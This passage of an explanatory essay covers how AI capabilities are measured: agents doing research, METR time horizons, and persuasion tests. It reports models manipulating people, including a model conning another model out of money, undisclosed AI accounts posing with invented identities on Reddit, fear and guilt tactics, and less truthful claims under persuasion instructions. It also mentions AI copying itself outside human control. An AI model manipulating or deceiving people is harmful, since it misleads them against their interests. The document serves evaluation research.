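They rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six overall. The agents had done all the engineering without help and proposed sensible ideas, but they dismissed those ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways.

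Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, reached a more favourable result. Both had worked on SWE-bench Verified at OpenAI, but their new test does not compare coding ability. In each of eight tasks, the model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate model writes and runs the code. They recruited 24 human experts to attempt the tasks under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

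They measured how efficiently each model used computing:

compute multiplier = computing the expert needed ÷ computing the model needed to reach the same result

If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

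Progress looks much slower when measured by the quality of the final results, with scores doubling about every 14.6 months and no sign of acceleration. The two measures can differ partly because the run with the worse final result counts as having used all 40 hours, even if it stopped improving early. A model that ends only slightly ahead of the expert can therefore have a large multiplier.

Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that are easy to score. When they hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although the sample was too small for the drop to be statistically significant. They also classified 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that was new to the research literature. The human experts didn't produce one either, so the tasks probably gave little reason to invent anything.

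Claude Opus 4.8 wrote both rejected papers but had a TasteVal multiplier of 0.84, close to the best human experts, so better models do not explain TasteVal's more favourable result. The model did well when given a goal and a score, but badly when it had to decide what would count as a good answer. Epoch's test falls in between, because the models had a score to improve but needed a new idea to improve it much.

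The three studies also set different standards. In TasteVal, people worked under the same limits as the models. Epoch compared its models with a successful published method, which most human attempts would presumably not match either. The papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study came from researchers who had spent months on their questions. Neither Epoch nor Kirgis and colleagues tested what a human researcher could have done with the same time and computing. Their results therefore show that the models fell short of good finished research, but not how far they were from a typical researcher.

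### The case for coding tests

AI can speed up research without conducting it alone, so coding is still worth measuring. In the Import AI newsletter, Clark calls SWE-bench a reliable proxy for coding skill and says that most people he meets at leading AI companies now program entirely through AI. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* reports that AI agents write code and run experiments at these companies, while people still set priorities and judge the results. Most of the researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 expected models that could solve the existing engineering tests to significantly accelerate AI research.

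There is now some evidence that they were right. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a November assessment of Anthropic by METR, which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research.

Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the researchers behind the study of unpublished papers, argue in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the slowest part of research will limit the overall pace. They cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Making half the work 100 times faster would make the whole process only about twice as fast. This is slower than the explosive progress some people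 fear, but it would still halve the time available to develop safeguards for each new level of capability.

Automatic grading also leaves less room for testers' hopes and expectations to affect the results. The reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study knew that AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Conference reviewers are also inconsistent. When a leading AI conference had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that repeating the review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. AI judges do not solve the problem, since Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* found that small changes in the set-up could produce very different verdicts.

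But an automatic grader measures only what its designers programmed it to measure. In Epoch's test, scores improved through repeated training runs, and people discovered that the improvements were meaningless only by reading the models' work. Automatic grading is therefore easiest to justify as one part of a test, with people checking how a model got its score.

Epoch AI has also tried starting from the work itself, using existing literature and brainstorming to list more than sixty tasks that make up research at a leading AI company. It then rated how far current AI can automate each task on a scale from 0 to 5. The ratings are less objective than test scores, but they can include work that nobody has yet found a way to test.

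## Human working time as the unit of AI capability

A score of 80% on one coding benchmark may show less ability than 40% on another, and neither number means much to someone who hasn't seen the tasks. Benchmarks also saturate too quickly for a single one to be useful for comparing a 2019 model with a 2025 model. In March 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed a common scale based on how long a person would need to do the same work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

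METR's "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" was written with dangerous capabilities in mind. Its introduction mentions AI that could develop weapons or copy itself outside human control, and companies that had promised safeguards based on measured capabilities. The paper credits the idea of using human time to a 2023 proposal by Ngo, so the unit existed before METR's data, but the tasks METR had available determined what it could measure in that unit.

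### The tasks and the people who timed them

The first paper used about 170 tasks from three sets:

- HCAST supplied 97 varied software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours.
- RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems, each rated at eight hours.
- Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) supplied 66 single-step tasks that take between one and 30 seconds.

In one task, which takes a person three seconds, the model has to pick out which of four files is a shell script (a file of commands). Another takes a person 56 minutes and involves working out the rules for converting data between two formats from examples, then writing a program to do it. METR wrote the SWAA tasks so that it could include old models. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of only two seconds, so longer tasks would have shown almost nothing about it.

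METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them as they attempted the tasks. Their more than 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person took an hour and another took four, the length is two hours. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks themselves.

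On the two longer sets, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, or about half. A model that succeeds half the time is therefore not obviously less reliable than the people METR hired, although METR says people often failed for irrelevant reasons.

The length of a task also depends on who does it. On a few of METR's own programming jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. When METR describes a task as two hours long, that is closer to the time a newly hired freelancer would need than to the time someone who knows the project would need.

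### From successes to a time horizon

Each model attempts each task about eight times, and a program decides whether each attempt passes. Longer tasks have lower success rates. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the model's passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. Because the curve uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as the same distance as going from eight hours to 16.

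Suppose a model had these results, which are invented:

| Human time for the task | Success rate (invented) |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% |

A curve with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 passes through all three points. With β = 1, the formula simplifies to p = h / (h + t), which gives 60/75 = 80% for the 15-minute task and 60/300 = 20% for the four-hour task. The model's 50% horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. If a later model succeeded half the time on four-hour tasks, the 50% horizon would have doubled twice. For the real models in the paper, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

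A one-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, and models usually finish much faster. A model with that horizon does not have a 50% chance of success on every one-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

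Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's o3, the most capable model in the paper, had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

### What the available tasks left out

A program had to grade every task, so METR needed clear instructions and checkable answers. The tasks also had to be self-contained, because neither the people nor the models had prior context on the projects. None of the tasks required negotiating with a colleague or waiting for a customer to reply.

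In January 2026, Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, wrote for METR that the team "did the least work we could to establish a sufficiently robust result". Making tasks and timing people were both extremely expensive. This is unusually direct evidence that cost limited a benchmark. Even so, METR used SWE-bench Verified only as a check, although it already came with estimates of how long each bug would take to fix. The horizon doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks, so relying on the ready-made dataset would have made progress look about twice as fast.

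In the first paper, METR also rated the longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both.

Time horizons differ widely between kinds of work. According to Kwa's note for METR, horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. A model with a one-hour horizon on software might therefore manage only about a minute of visual computer use. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls human time a "common currency" for very different tasks, but notes that AI can quickly do some work that would take people extremely long. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs,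 the price of a job should reflect the hours it takes, yet OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate, and Kwa does not know why.

The concept also becomes vague beyond METR's tasks. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who gets none. METR had no tasks that involved interacting with a person, so Kwa says "there is no right answer". For long projects, the available tasks determine what a time horizon means as well as how accurately METR can measure it.

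### How precise the readings are

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from one hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. The upper bound is about eleven times the lower. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

The interval for Opus 4.5 was so wide mainly because the suite had few long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, so METR estimated how long the others would take. The interval for Opus 4.5 narrowed to between about three and 12 hours, but the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR had no strict rule for choosing tasks, and it says the new suite probably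 measures a slightly different quantity.

Claude Opus 4.6 soon reached the limits of this suite as well, with a horizon of about 12 hours and an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how sensitive this estimate was. If the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen to nine hours, even though it would have performed better. This is because failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public cut the horizon to seven hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because of the model's high scores on the five remaining RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on them.

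The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest times are probably overestimates, because extreme values in noisy data usually are. Correcting for this might reduce the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

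Another correction, counting failed human attempts, works in the opposite direction. METR ignores these attempts, although someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task may take longer than that. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including them raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The two errors may partly cancel out, but the extent is unknown.

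In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The suite had no task longer than 30 hours, so there was little data on the task length at which the strongest models' success rates fell to 50%.

### The nearly flat stretch from two to 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's human time makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption in October, using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They let the relationship between human time and AI difficulty bend:

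log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log t)

Here α is a model's ability, β is the same for all models, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's approach assumes that f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian required only that f be smooth and never fall as tasks get longer.

The fitted line is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. A typical 25-minute task was barely harder for AI than a typical three-minute one. A model could therefore raise its horizon from three minutes to 30 with a fairly small improvement, but it would need a much larger one to go from 30 minutes to five hours, which is also a tenfold increase.

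The flat stretch mostly affects models from around the time of GPT-4, whose horizons are 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their revised horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The new method also predicted results better on tasks left out of the fitting. The latest readings have other problems, but the flat stretch is not a reason to distrust them, because the old and new curves almost coincide for the strongest models.

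Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's ability, α, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's original plot (R² = 0.996). The trend therefore appears even without the assumption that difficulty rises evenly with human time, which is reassuring. But the match gives less reason for confidence in the unit, because METR's plot may reflect models' general ability on these tasks, with hours and minutes as loose labels for it.

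They checked only whether human time predicts difficulty and whether equal increases mean the same thing all along the scale. They assumed that the tasks represented real work and that METR had measured human time well, the points most critics dispute. They also warned that the roughly straight relationship may not continue beyond 30 hours.

That warning matters for attempts to use the unit without timing people. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes estimating task difficulty from models' results and converting it into human time, which would make it much cheaper to apply time horizons to new benchmarks. But if the relationship between difficulty and human time changes unexpectedly, as it does between two and 30 minutes, the predicted times could be badly wrong, with no human timings to reveal the mistake.

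### Use for cyberattacks and forecasts

Cybersecurity tests already used human time as a measure. METR's own suite includes cybersecurity tasks, and Cybench's puzzles and AISI's simulated company network both come with human completion times. Hours of labour suit this field because they roughly indicate how much an attacker could save by using AI instead of hiring people.

However, these hours are not equivalent. Cybench uses the time of the first team to solve a puzzle, METR averages the times of its successful contractors, and AISI's figure is an estimate. A one-hour puzzle on Cybench might take METR's contractors much longer. Faulty tasks also pose the greatest risk where tasks are long and scarce. For example, finding the exposed flag in Cybench's longest puzzle would count as more than a day of skilled work in a time horizon.

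Forecasters have adopted the unit even more eagerly. Transformer reported that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Kwa and colleagues extended the trend and projected that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A LessWrong post on *METR time horizons* calculated from the January 2026 update that horizons were growing about tenfold a year. The post said this rate suggested a median of three years until artificial general intelligence, though it predicted that growth would slow.

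These forecasts depend heavily on the rate chosen. Going from 12 hours to 167 hours takes about 3.8 doublings. That would take a little over two years at the original paper's rate of one doubling every 207 days, but about 11 months at the enlarged suite's rate since 2024 of one every 89 days. METR notes that in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, changing a single assumption about how growth will accelerate can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

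In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Less than two months later, after joining METR, Cotra (2026) wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but the prediction was also in hours on METR's tasks, so any later measurement used to test it will have the same problem.

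### Whether the trend survives the errors

METR's main defence is that the slope of the trend is more reliable than any single estimate of a model's horizon. If a suite contains tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long by a similar factor, which raises the line on a logarithmic plot without making it steeper. If every horizon were ten times too long, the line would be about 3.3 doublings too high. At seven months per doubling, each milestone would arrive about two years later than predicted. That is a large error for a company planning its safeguards, but it would not change the conclusion that progress is exponential.

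Independent checks mostly support the exponential trend in time horizons. ErnestScribbler varied how the analysis treated human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *How to game the METR plot* argued that there was too little data for reliable conclusions and questioned the use of a logistic curve. A METR employee replied that many other curves also produce the exponential trend. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

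The defence is weaker when the error varies with task length. Most of METR's longest tasks have no successful human timings. If METR has overestimated their length, newer models will look too capable while older ones will be little affected, which would exaggerate any recent acceleration. Kwa acknowledged this problem after a colleague pointed it out. METR may also have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could cause a similar bias, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this. Enlarging the task suite shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The seven-month doubling time since 2019 is therefore more reliable than claims about how much progress has sped up recently.

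A reliable slope also helps little with a capability threshold, because a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what that model can do. METR had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol and relied partly on the long-term trend. A trend gives a reasonable expectation for the next model, but it is least useful when that model is unusually capable.

Some critics accept the trend on benchmarks but doubt that it describes real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's data with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use by their own staff. One extrapolation puts the leading 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

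Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation, which used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines many benchmarks. METR's own data gave Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February. If that horizon had doubled every 89 days, it would have reached only five or six hours by September. This is still more than 25 times OpenAI's figure, so Naam's central point holds: success on tidy tasks does not carry over directly to work inside a company.

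The rest of the gap is harder to explain. METR's contractors were much slower than people who knew the code, so a large part of the gap could disappear if the companies counted the hours of experienced staff. Staff may also give models jobs that are vaguer than METR's tasks, or impossible. Training on automatically graded work may inflate benchmark results too, and Kwa notes that METR can fully avoid this only by making its gradable tasks more realistic than the developers' own.

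### The November 2026 update

METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 under a title that gives both main conclusions, that AI R&D-relevant model capabilities "are improving rapidly" and that they "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR still claims fast progress but now gives more prominence to the limits of its measurements.

METR's update included tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that required judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did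 worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR added these tasks after its old suite had become too easy, but it already considered judgement and messiness important. Kwa and colleagues had reported in the first paper, when the best horizon was still under two hours, that models did worse on messier work. From the start, then, METR wanted to measure more than its tasks covered. Widening the tasks meant giving up some of the convenience of automatic scoring, because METR's researchers had to judge for themselves whether each proposed test was any good.

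## Reddit arguments as the measure of persuasion

Persuasion is harder to score than code because no program can check whether an argument has changed someone's mind. As a partial substitute for such a check, OpenAI used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with about four million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta".

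OpenAI was worried about persuasion before it built a test from the forum. The first version of its safety policy, published in December 2023, included persuasion among the risks it covered (OpenAI, 2023). The policy's highest level, Critical, applied to a model that could "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief against their own interest, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post by the blogger thezvi.

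### Ratings from strangers

OpenAI (2024) describes the test in its safety report on the o1 model. Staff collected posts from the forum, along with persuasive human replies, and had models write replies to the same posts. Human evaluators then read each post with either a human reply or a model's reply and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 ratings.

The forum's records show whether a human reply changed the poster's mind. OpenAI had no such record for replies that a model wrote later, so it relied on other people's ratings. An evaluator with no stake in the question may rate an argument highly even if it would not persuade anyone who holds the opposing view.

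Some evidence, though from AI judges, suggests that it is hard for outsiders to predict what will change a poster's mind. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on 3,016 pairs of replies from the forum. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had won a delta. The models played the part of the poster, read the replies one at a time, and judged whether each would change the poster's view. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Human evaluators may do better, but OpenAI did not report checking their ratings against the deltas.

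The same doubt applies to two of OpenAI's other persuasion tests, in which the target was also a model. In one, the model being tested played a con artist trying to get money from GPT-4o. OpenAI (2025) reports that o3-mini, without its usual safety training, got a payment in 79% of these conversations, although it collected only 9% of the money available. Conning GPT-4o is closer to manipulation than writing a forum reply is, but the result may be better evidence about GPT-4o than about people.

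### What the percentile hides

OpenAI reports scores on the Reddit test as percentiles, which it defines as the chance that evaluators rate a random model reply as more persuasive than a random human one. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored roughly between the 80th and 90th percentiles. OpenAI defines "clear superhuman performance" as a score above the 95th percentile.

The invented ratings below show how little this number can reveal:

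| Example | Human replies | Model replies | Model's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow lead | Nine rated 3, one rated 5 | All rated 4 | 90th |
| Wide lead | Nine rated 1, one rated 5 | All rated 4 | 90th |
| Uneven model | All rated 3 | Half rated 1, half rated 5 | 50th |

The models with narrow and wide leads are both at the 90th percentile, although the first beats most human replies by one point and the second by three. In both examples, the best human reply beats everything the model wrote. The uneven model looks average, but someone who generated several replies and posted only the best would do very well with it.

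Ties also affect the percentile. If human and model replies were equally good and their ratings were spread evenly from 1 to 5, a fifth of the comparisons would be ties. The model would then win only 40% of the time under OpenAI's definition.

OpenAI described o1's arguments as "similarly persuasive" to human writing on the same topics. This is puzzling because o1 scored 80% to 90%, and equally good writing should score about 50% or less. The 95% mark is also hard to interpret. A model that moves from the 90th percentile to the 95th wins 19 comparisons out of 20 instead of 18, and we can't infer from that gain whether it can talk people into harming themselves.

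### From manipulation to debate

The Critical threshold was about getting people to act against their own interest, but the forum test didn't require anyone to act or even change their mind. The model wrote one reply and could not respond to objections. In OpenAI's example post, the poster argues that guests should take off their shoes, and OpenAI's list of tests describes the capability being measured as "argumentative reasoning". People who post on the forum have also asked to hear the other side, which people being manipulated rarely do.

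The archive therefore narrowed what OpenAI measured to the quality of single written arguments. A model could be mediocre at this kind of debate and still be good at winning a lonely person's trust. OpenAI justified using the forum by calling it an "established and reputable resource for persuasion analysis". This supports using it to study arguments but doesn't show that success at arguing predicts success at manipulation.

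### The experiment on the live forum

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich measured whether AI replies changed the posters' own minds, which OpenAI's test could not measure. According to their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), they used AI-powered accounts to reply to 1,061 new posts without revealing that a model had written the replies. For each post, they generated 16 possible replies, and another model chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the replies for harmful content.

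The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post. Personalised replies also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from their Reddit history. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. The table compares the results with those of human users, including "experts" who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

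| Type of reply | Share that won a delta | Percentile among all users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 99th | 98th |
| Generic | 16.8% | 98th | 96th |
| Trained on winning comments | 9.0% | 88th | 75th |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | – | – |

The Zurich percentiles rank people by how often their comments won deltas, whereas OpenAI's percentile compares individual replies. So the Zurich results are not evidence that the models had passed OpenAI's 95% mark.

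The researchers excluded posts that were later deleted, which left 478 posts, or about 160 for each kind of reply. If posters who were unconvinced deleted their posts more often, the success rates are too high. The difference between personalised and generic replies is too small to show that personalisation helped. The model trained on past winning replies did worst, which suggests that imitating them was not a good way to persuade people. A delta can also mark a small change of view. In an example the researchers give, a poster awards a delta to a reply that raised factors the poster had ignored, without saying that they have changed sides.

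The experiment broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, and the people in it had not agreed to take part. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell, asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people. The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules.

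The false identities also make the results harder to interpret, because invented experience may have made the replies more convincing. Half of all replies in Chen and colleagues' sample had won a delta, compared with 57% of those that combined reasoning, emotion and a claim to credibility, such as personal experience. A model that can invent a suitable life story for every post has an advantage over an honest human. The experiment was therefore an unfair comparison of arguments, but it was more relevant to manipulation than OpenAI's test, since a real manipulator would probably lie too.

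The university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher, but it considered the risks minimal and the findings too important to suppress. The researchers then decided not to publish, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit's top lawyer called the study an "improper and highly unethical experiment" and was considering legal action.

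The forum's moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's data, without experimenting on people who had not consented. That is an advantage of using an archive, but researchers could also recruit volunteers and measure whether their opinions changed. By 2024, one such study had found that conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. OpenAI could have used a similar design, so convenience probably explains part of its choice.

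### OpenAI drops persuasion and Google DeepMind adds manipulation

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks covered by its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The policy tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of its dangers needed society-wide solutions. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying with its tools and investigate misuse, including influence operations.

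In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions to the decision for Fortune. Courtney Radsch, a Brookings fellow, said it ignored people for whom persuasion could be especially dangerous, such as children and those living under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was putting revenue first. An anonymous AI safety researcher thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle the problem, and said persuasion was difficult to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

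The blogger thezvi thought only the requirement for immediate or irreversible harm could explain the exclusion, and argued that persuasion could meet that requirement. People who have been persuaded may not want to undo the change and may resist anyone who tries. This is a good objection to treating persuasion as reversible by default, although it applies best to a model far more persuasive than those OpenAI had tested.

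The change also removed a possible obstacle to releasing models. Under the earlier policy, OpenAI could not release a model that still rated High for persuasion after safeguards, and it had rated o1 and o3-mini Medium, one level below. There is no direct evidence that this influenced OpenAI's decision, but Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune that it would be troubling if companies dropped risks just as their models approached them.

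OpenAI's policy asks for tests that closely reflect the potential for severe harm, and ratings of forum replies do not. OpenAI did not say that persuasion failed this requirement. Still, requiring a risk to be measurable gives a company with only a weak test for a danger a reason to stop tracking that danger instead of building a better test.

Google DeepMind took the opposite approach five months later. In September 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a new threshold for harmful manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" in high-stakes settings, leading to severe harm. The definition refers to changes over the course of interactions with a model, so a test of single arguments would not be enough.

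### Measuring what people believe and do

Google DeepMind's test is much closer to its definition than OpenAI's was. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model tried to influence participants' views on public policy, investments or food supplements over at least five exchanges. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead.

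Participants recorded their views on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after, then had chances to act on them. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition or donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group. The group was fictitious, which the researchers told them only at the end. Unlike the Reddit users, participants knew they were in a study.

The model did best in finance, where it changed more people's minds than the cards did and led more people to stake a bonus on their chosen investments. In public policy, it changed opinions and made people more willing to sign a petition, but it had no significant effect on donations. It did worst in health. Results in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States, so a test in one country may not predict results in another.

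Akbulut and colleagues also counted manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in the policy conversations. The model used them in 30.3% of its replies when told to, and in 8.8% when given only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions were about equally effective in the policy experiments. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less success, and attacks on other groups with more. These are only correlations, unadjusted for the number of comparisons, but they suggest that counting manipulative tactics is not a substitute for measuring what people do.

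Some people will have changed their minds for good reasons. The experiments measure influence of every kind, so they cannot show how much of it was manipulation.

### Conversation and the meaning of "superhuman"

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how much persuasive effect a single-message format misses. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. For both models, conversation shifted participants' views by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 7 for the message. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

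Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked better, but it could also make the model less truthful. With that instruction, 62% of the factual claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This would show up in OpenAI's percentile only if evaluators spotted the false claims and marked them down. Here too, researchers used some material that was already available, taking many of the issues from the website of YouGov, a polling company.

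A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

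AI's advantage seems to come largely from speed and volume. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited AI to roughly human length and speed, it only matched the coached debaters. A contest between finished arguments, like OpenAI's, gives people as long as they need to write, so it doesn't measure the advantage of speed.

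The study also gives "superhuman" a clearer meaning than OpenAI's 95th percentile. It estimated the average effect of each human persuader, and none did better than the AI. But a persuader that is superhuman in this sense is still far from the old Critical threshold. Among people who began by opposing the position they heard, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. About half of those who talked to AI were still unconvinced, and supporting a policy is a much smaller step than acting against one's own interest.

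### Long relationships and whole populations

All these experiments tested the effects of brief contact with a model. OpenAI acknowledged in January 2025 that repeated contact over weeks or months might have effects its tests did not capture. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship, romance and mental health among the settings they did not study. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for a year may respond to it quite differently from a paid participant who has used it for ten minutes.

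The experiments may also overstate the danger, because participants are paid to read what the model writes. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study notes that it is unclear whether people would choose to have long political discussions with AI outside a survey. In everyday life, people can close the chat window, and they also hear from friends, journalists and rival campaigns, some of which will also use AI.

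Effects on a whole population are even harder to measure. A shift of a few points might matter a great deal if one system talked to millions of voters, or very little if competing systems pushed them in opposite directions. Researchers cannot work out the overall effect from one-to-one conversations alone, because people also influence one another. Ethical concerns also limit the experiments they can run. Akbulut and colleagues say it would be indefensible to cause participants real harm, and an experiment on a whole electorate would be worse.

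Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so AI companies already have records of repeated contact. These records would be a convenient source for the next persuasion test, but researchers could not tell from them what people would have believed without the chatbot.

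## Training compute as a legal stand-in for danger

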